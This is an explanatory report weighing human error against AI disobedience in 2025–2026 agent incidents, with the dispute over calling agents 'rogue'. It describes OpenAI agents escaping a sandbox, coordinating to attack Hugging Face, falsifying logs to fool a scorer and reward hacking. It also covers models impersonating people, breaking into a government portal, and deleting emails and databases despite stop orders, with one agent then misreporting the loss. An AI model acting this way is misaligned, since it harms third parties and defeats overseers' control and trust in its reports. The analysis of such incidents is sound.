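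| | Harm would have occurred anyway | Harm required a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **A competent person would have avoided it** | A manager tells an agent to delete the wrong folder, and it does | A firm lets an agent delete its only copy of some records for no good reason, and the agent does so against orders |
| **A competent person would not have avoided it** | An agent installs a routine update, as instructed, with a flaw that nobody had discovered | A carefully tested agent with only the access it needs breaks a clear rule for the first time |

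The common view is that AI does what people tell it to do and that its failures are people's fault. Both claims are true in the top left case. In the top right case, the firm made a serious mistake, but the agent still disobeyed. An accident can therefore involve both a careless company and a disobedient system, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

### Where the tests are hard to apply

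It can be hard to tell what people knew at the time. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in the wind in 1940, four months after it opened. According to the official investigators, nobody had realised that the wind forces that had wrecked much lighter bridges could affect one so large. Later critics thought the designers should have paid more attention to those earlier collapses. People are also expected to know more after each failure. Once companies have read about an agent that escaped from a test environment, they can no longer say that nobody expected such an escape.

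The second test is hardest to apply when people leave a limit unspoken. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, mention an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. If the instruction was only to book a place, the agent carried it out. But any human assistant would have known not to cancel strangers' bookings, so the agent exceeded an evident limit of the task. A defender of the common view can reply that the user should have stated that limit. The first test helps here, because few competent people would think to add "without cancelling anyone else's place".

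Huang sees a more general gap between the task a user authorises, the operations an agent carries out, and their combined outcome. Every operation may be permitted even if nobody would have agreed to the outcome. Huang draws on a Google DeepMind proposal to suggest that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the user has "granted a license" rather than defined a task. This is useful advice for agent developers but too strict as a rule for assigning blame. Someone who asks a travel agent to arrange a good holiday has not given the agent permission to steal, even though nobody can formally specify a good holiday.

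### The dispute over "rogue"

In 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems, this argument centred on the word "rogue". Critics say the word suggests a will that machines do not have and excuses the companies that run them. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, put it much as Samuel had in 1960: "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions." He argued that AI's mistakes are coding errors or come from a lack of rules for writing code, and that calling an AI rogue shifts liability away from the coder.

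Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, took a similar view that September. According to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, he said that he would resist talk of agents that "break loose" with desires of their own, and that companies' audit trails had shown the systems carrying out their instructions. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argued that "rogue" implies independently deciding to do something prohibited, and that OpenAI did not appear to have prohibited its agents from hacking into outside servers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), a law scholar made the same point more generally, arguing that people who do not specify what software may do should not be surprised when it tries everything.

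These critics are right that a company is at fault when it fails to set limits. But Lewis's and Ferguson's accounts of how the systems behaved are too simple. A model's habits come from training, not from lines of code that someone wrote badly, and AISI found models breaking explicit rules in its tests. Higgins may be right about some incidents, but not all of them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, describes OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate "despite restrictions on such activity".

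Some people object to the word "rogue" without claiming that agents are obedient. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, compares releasing such an agent to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged cars, he writes, nobody would say that it had gone rogue, because dogs are unpredictable and attaching the trimmer was dumb. But his comparison implies that the owner cannot rely on the dog to do as it is told. Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the incidents show the limits of AI's general intelligence. They say a person whose plan had become absurd would step back and question it, whereas a language model keeps extending the story it is in. If they are right, the agents still disobeyed, but the remedy is different.

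Those who defend the word "rogue", or at least the worry behind it, answer that a system can deviate without intent. The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026) defines a rogue agent as a machine with a goal, and enough autonomy to pursue it, that takes "unsanctioned paths", whether or not it hates anyone. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, likewise writes that the risk does not depend on whether models have volition or consciousness. A United Nations scientific panel, cited in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, defines loss of control by whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system.

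Nate Soares, quoted by DT Next, said that OpenAI's agents had committed cybercrimes "on their own initiative". This is fair if he means that no person chose the break-in, but it does not show that the agents had a purpose apart from the test. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the debate over whether AIs would turn against humans "can now be laid to rest", partly because an agent had deleted a researcher's emails against her explicit instructions. The deletion is good evidence of disobedience but not of hostility. According to The Indian Express, Kapoor and Narayanan see little evidence so far that agents have lasting goals of their own.

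Companies can also avoid blame without calling a system "rogue". Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies describe a system as autonomous and hard to control when the harm is spectacular, but as a mere tool that an operator misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". The second description shifts blame to the operator, as in Elish's crumple zone.

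Kapoor and Narayanan think companies should be liable for what their agents do, even though nobody yet knows how to prevent every future incident. This kind of liability does not require human error in the narrow sense. Whether an agent intended anything may still matter in criminal law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, writes that consumer protection liability extends to the actions of autonomous agents, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

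Lawmakers have faced a similar problem before. For centuries, English juries could declare an object that had killed someone a "deodand", which its owner then had to forfeit. The New Indian Express reports that a jury declared a Great Western Railway locomotive a deodand after a crash at Sonning in 1841 and valued it at £1,000. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and, within days, gave the families of people killed in accidents the right to sue. The families had to show neglect or some other wrongful act by a person or company, which is close to the first of the two tests.

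## The incidents of 2025 and 2026

The argument over the word "rogue" was mostly about a small number of real incidents. In nearly all of them, people made mistakes and an AI system did something nobody had asked it to do. The most serious happened in July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

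OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent had to exploit a specific flaw in a specific program and capture a flag to prove it had succeeded. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and was not supposed to reach the internet or the other agents.

On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software, and some got onto the internet. Over the next few days they used login details that people had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run programs on its servers. According to OpenAI, the agents took more login details, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with tests of this kind,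 as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unofficial message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

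### What people did wrong

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks, roughly 270 to 360, cannot be solved through the intended flaw. OpenAI's lower figure may mean that this estimate is too high, or that models solved some tasks in other ways. OpenAI also let some agents work for much longer than its customers' agents can, and the agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board.

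Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors studied how OpenAI marked the test. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, they found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. In the earlier formula for shortcuts, the penalty L is therefore zero. If the task is impossible, the chance of honest success p is also zero, so the agent does better by cheating unless the monitor always catches it. A test mark does not change a model as a training reward does, so this finding explains more of the agents' behaviour if OpenAI had used similar marking in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation.

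OpenAI had switched off the classifiers its products use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. It also gave the agents shorter and more general standing instructions than its products use, and no second model reviewed risky actions before they happened. Switching off safeguards was reasonable for this purpose, but it made the sandbox much more important, and by July OpenAI had several reasons to doubt the sandbox.

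The first was on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to break through the internal service to reach the files. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes on that service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access.

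On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Investigators traced the activity to the run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity continued until it overloaded the service on 4 July.

OpenAI then took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance, although the staff who investigated on 27 June had seen it. Agents set up a new board the day after the tests resumed. As before the accident at Three Mile Island, people in one part of an organisation had seen a danger that others needed to know about.

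OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The staff on call on 27 June knew that agents under test were communicating in a way nobody had authorised and using the service to reach other parts of the network, though they didn't know that agents would later attack another company. Pausing one test would probably have caused little disruption. Their decision is perhaps the easiest in this case to call human error in the narrow sense.

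The agents' habits came at least partly from training. When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning after the incident, it found that they had earned rewards for probing their surroundings beyond the permitted bounds, and that this probing had increased over one of the training runs behind the experimental model. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a specified "updated" time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time there. The agent followed its instruction exactly but exceeded its intended access, and it received a reward.

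OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks, but uses too many to be sure that each can be solved as intended. An Anthropic experiment, which Financiarul also describes, supports this explanation. Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, and the model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In one, it attacked systems outside its task to get the right answers. Unless OpenAI knew about the trend during training, this part of the failure is human error only in the wide sense.

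### What the agents did beyond their instructions

Each agent was clearly instructed to use only the intended flaw and told that it would fail if it used another approach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed this rule extensively and went to great lengths to get round it. Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. They expected a checker to read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they set out to deceive it. OpenAI was not using any such checker, so the agents could have handed in the flags at once for a perfect score.

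This explains why agents that already had the answers attacked Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the scoring worked and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scoring seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of them. The exact proportions are uncertain because an AI model sorted the motives and Wijk and colleagues did not check its work closely. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions, but the attack was reward hacking on either account.

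Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, but they found none, which is still strong evidence against the view that the agents merely misunderstood. Even if Higgins is right that OpenAI had not forbidden attacks on outside servers, at least some agents recognised the limit without being told.

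A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen login details. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to.

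Some of these agents acted as coordinators and gave out assignments, and a quarter of the 100 joined at least partly because of an assignment or an agreed division of labour. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread from there. The agents could be said to have been obeying each other, but none of them had the authority to change the task, and a system that takes orders from anyone who writes to it is not under its owner's control.

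Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though the ones investigators found were all small trials. The agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and there was little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but nearly all the others never used the message board. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack joined in. In terms of the earlier formula f × d, the situation was uncommon, but agents in it deviated very often. The active agents were also a selected group, since most agents that found the board had been looking for a way to cheat.

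### One incident with two explanations

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the standing instructions and software of OpenAI's products. This is the best evidence that the set-up was to blame, because the same kind of model behaved far better in a different one. The result is less reassuring for a large group of agents, because a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and in July a single agent found the way in that hundreds of others then used.

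OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, and later understood that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, mentions experts who thought OpenAI might have botched its test environment, but he thinks that describing the attack as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi called the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of the misalignment.

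The last description fits the evidence best. Competent staff could have prevented the attack, at least by July, but it also would not have happened if the agents had kept to their task.

### Other tests that reached real targets

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. An outside company's misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used internally, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

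A very similar accident happened in May at Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. A Google Gemini model got onto the internet from a misconfigured sandbox and broke into three companies by guessing passwords and using exposed login details. Another case at Irregular involved a Meta model.

The human mistake in the Anthropic and Google cases is clear, and checking the connection before the test should have revealed it. It is harder to say how far the models disobeyed. They were doing hacking exercises, and a model that believes everything it can reach is part of the exercise might attack a real company by mistake. We would expect a careful human tester to check whether a target was part of the exercise. To judge a model by the same standard, we would need to know exactly what its instructions allowed and what it had noticed about its targets.

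The UK's AISI also gave models access to the live internet, in 122 test runs. In its July test of Mythos 5, the model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). AISI's later simulation of this incident, described above, suggested that the model's belief that its targets were simulated did not fully explain its behaviour.

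Anthropic published its own review in October and found that it was "very difficult to shift" Mythos 5 away from the attack once the model had started it. Mythos 5 continued even after being told it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. This differs from the shutdown experiments, where clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. AISI can be criticised for running an attack exercise on the live internet, but not for failing to foresee every false identity the model would invent. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

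Even after these disclosures, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task in October. It asked them for the official answers to non-existent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Nobody told them to hack anything, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a BleepingComputer report.

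About 40 agents nevertheless searched Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and confidential test records, and some posed as its staff. Epoch AI noticed and gave them a way to write to its real staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, along with more than 36,000 requests to a test address it had set up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

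The agents obeyed the order not to give up, so the people who gave it share the blame for what followed. Those people had also read, or could have read, what happened when OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks. But an agent could have persisted without impersonating anyone, by continuing to search public sources or to report that the problems did not exist. Researchers would have to give the same agents the same task without the order to find out how much it mattered.

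### Ordinary work

Most of the earlier cases began with a request to hack something, but a June 2026 incident did not. An experimental OpenAI model in training had to find how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin problems. When it couldn't find the figures, it gained access to a non-public part of a Medicare statistics service, ran commands there, and downloaded internal files and login details. According to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, OpenAI says the model did not reach any patient records.

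OpenAI apologised in September and admitted that it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner. By early October, it had counted five affected Australian institutions. OpenAI took a risk by letting an experimental model act on the live web without effective limits. But the request was harmless and easy to understand, and nobody would normally read it as permission to break into a government service.

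Anthropic disclosed several cases from everyday web tasks on 9 October. In one, it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The form was marked as spam and never reached the police, the Associated Press reports. Much of the fault lies with whoever designed the task, because an agent that has to invent things to do on real websites is likely to send somebody false information.

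*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) describes a clearer case of disobedience from the same disclosure, in which agents submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit. Agents also exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying for it.

The mailbox incident shows how an agent can lose an instruction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, and to wait for her approval before doing anything. This had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox. Her real mailbox was so large that the program had to condense its record of the conversation, and by her account the condensed record left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails and kept going despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to her computer and shut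 it down.

Yue said that trusting the agent with her real mailbox was a rookie mistake. The loss of her order to wait looks more like forgetting than refusal, as in the benchmarks with many instructions. But forgetting cannot explain why the agent carried on after she told it again to stop. Her program also let it delete emails without confirmation outside the conversation, so the order to wait was her only protection.

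In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company separated test databases from live ones. Many software teams already did this routinely, so Replit's failure to do it earlier was a mistake in the narrow sense, but the agent had also broken an explicit order.

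A similar loss happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem in a test environment and decided to fix it. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that contained the live database. The company should not have left such a powerful key where the agent could find it, but nobody had told the agent to use it.

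These stories do not prove that the suspected cause produced the damage. Researchers at Texas A&M University tested this by rebuilding 108 reported accidents offline, each alongside a version that was identical except that the suspected cause was removed. According to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*, they reproduced the original harm in 96 cases, though some required older or weaker models or changes to the environment. None of the five current models repeated the harm in more than about 30% of cases.

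In the 62 cases without an attacker, agents overlooked ordinary hazards, such as a live database shared with a test or a payment in the wrong unit. Among 72 cases with actual harm, the most common root causes were that the agent acted on the wrong target (23 cases) or could take serious actions without confirmation or limits (21). The first is mostly an error by the agent, and the second by the people who set it up. Reminding the agent of a rule, such as not to change something, did not prevent most of the harm. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, but OpenAI had changed the agents' software as well as their instructions.

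Efforts to make a model safer may also have side effects. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after a reset of its working context, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects but is not certain that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. If so, the incident would be human error only in the wide sense.

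### Inquiries, and what outsiders can check

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Bonta also alleges that when an agent escaped on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes but took another two hours to stop the training run.

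No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. Whether the attack was foreseeable is relevant to the first of the two tests for human error, but a judgment against OpenAI would not show that its agents had followed their instructions. Fifteen states separately demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reported that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough.

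Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies responsible for them. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could study and could remove anything from their report that was not already public. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's account of that, like its hundredfold figure, has not been independently confirmed. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and took some time to notice errors it had made.

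Other disclosures usually contain less detail. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, collected 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only about 14 of the disclosures (24%) fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, so outsiders cannot reliably divide the blame in most cases.

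Like METR's list of 44, the known cases are not a representative sample. OpenAI has told dozens of outside organisations about unwanted activity by its models and has not finished its review, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Outsiders have also discovered some activity. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government archive, but could not confidently link them to OpenAI. Cross also cites a survey by the security company Salt Security in which almost half of security and technology professionals reported confirmed or suspected unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. Because the survey combines confirmed and suspected cases, it gives a poor estimate of how many organisations were affected, and it does not show what share of agents' tasks went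 wrong.

### Human and machine contributions

| Case | What people did wrong | What the system did beyond its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Set tasks that nobody had solved; relied on a doubtful sandbox with other safeguards off; let a run continue after an alarm; rewarded similar behaviour in training | Used forbidden methods and attacked an outside company, often after noting that this was out of scope |
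| Anthropic's three breaches, April to July 2026 | Left a test environment connected to the internet | Entered three real organisations' systems, possibly taking them for part of the exercise |
| Gemini at Irregular, May 2026 | Misconfigured the sandbox | Broke into three real companies, possibly for the same reason |
| Mythos 5 at AISI, July 2026 | Ran an attack exercise on the live internet | Used false identities against a real person; Anthropic found it hard to redirect |
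| Trajectory Labs, October 2026 | Set an impossible task, ordered agents never to give up, and let them reach a real website | Sought confidential records and posed as staff |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Let an experimental model use the live web without effective limits; told the authorities late | Broke into a service to answer a question about public spending |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Told a model to invent and perform tasks on real web pages | Sent a false tip about a murder |
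| Mailbox, February 2026 | Gave an agent the power to delete real emails after trying it on a small mailbox | Deleted emails without approval and ignored orders to stop |
| Replit, July 2025 | Gave an agent access to a live database without separating it from tests | Deleted the database against an explicit order and wrongly said it could not be restored |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Left a powerful access key where an agent could find it | Used the key without permission and deleted live data |
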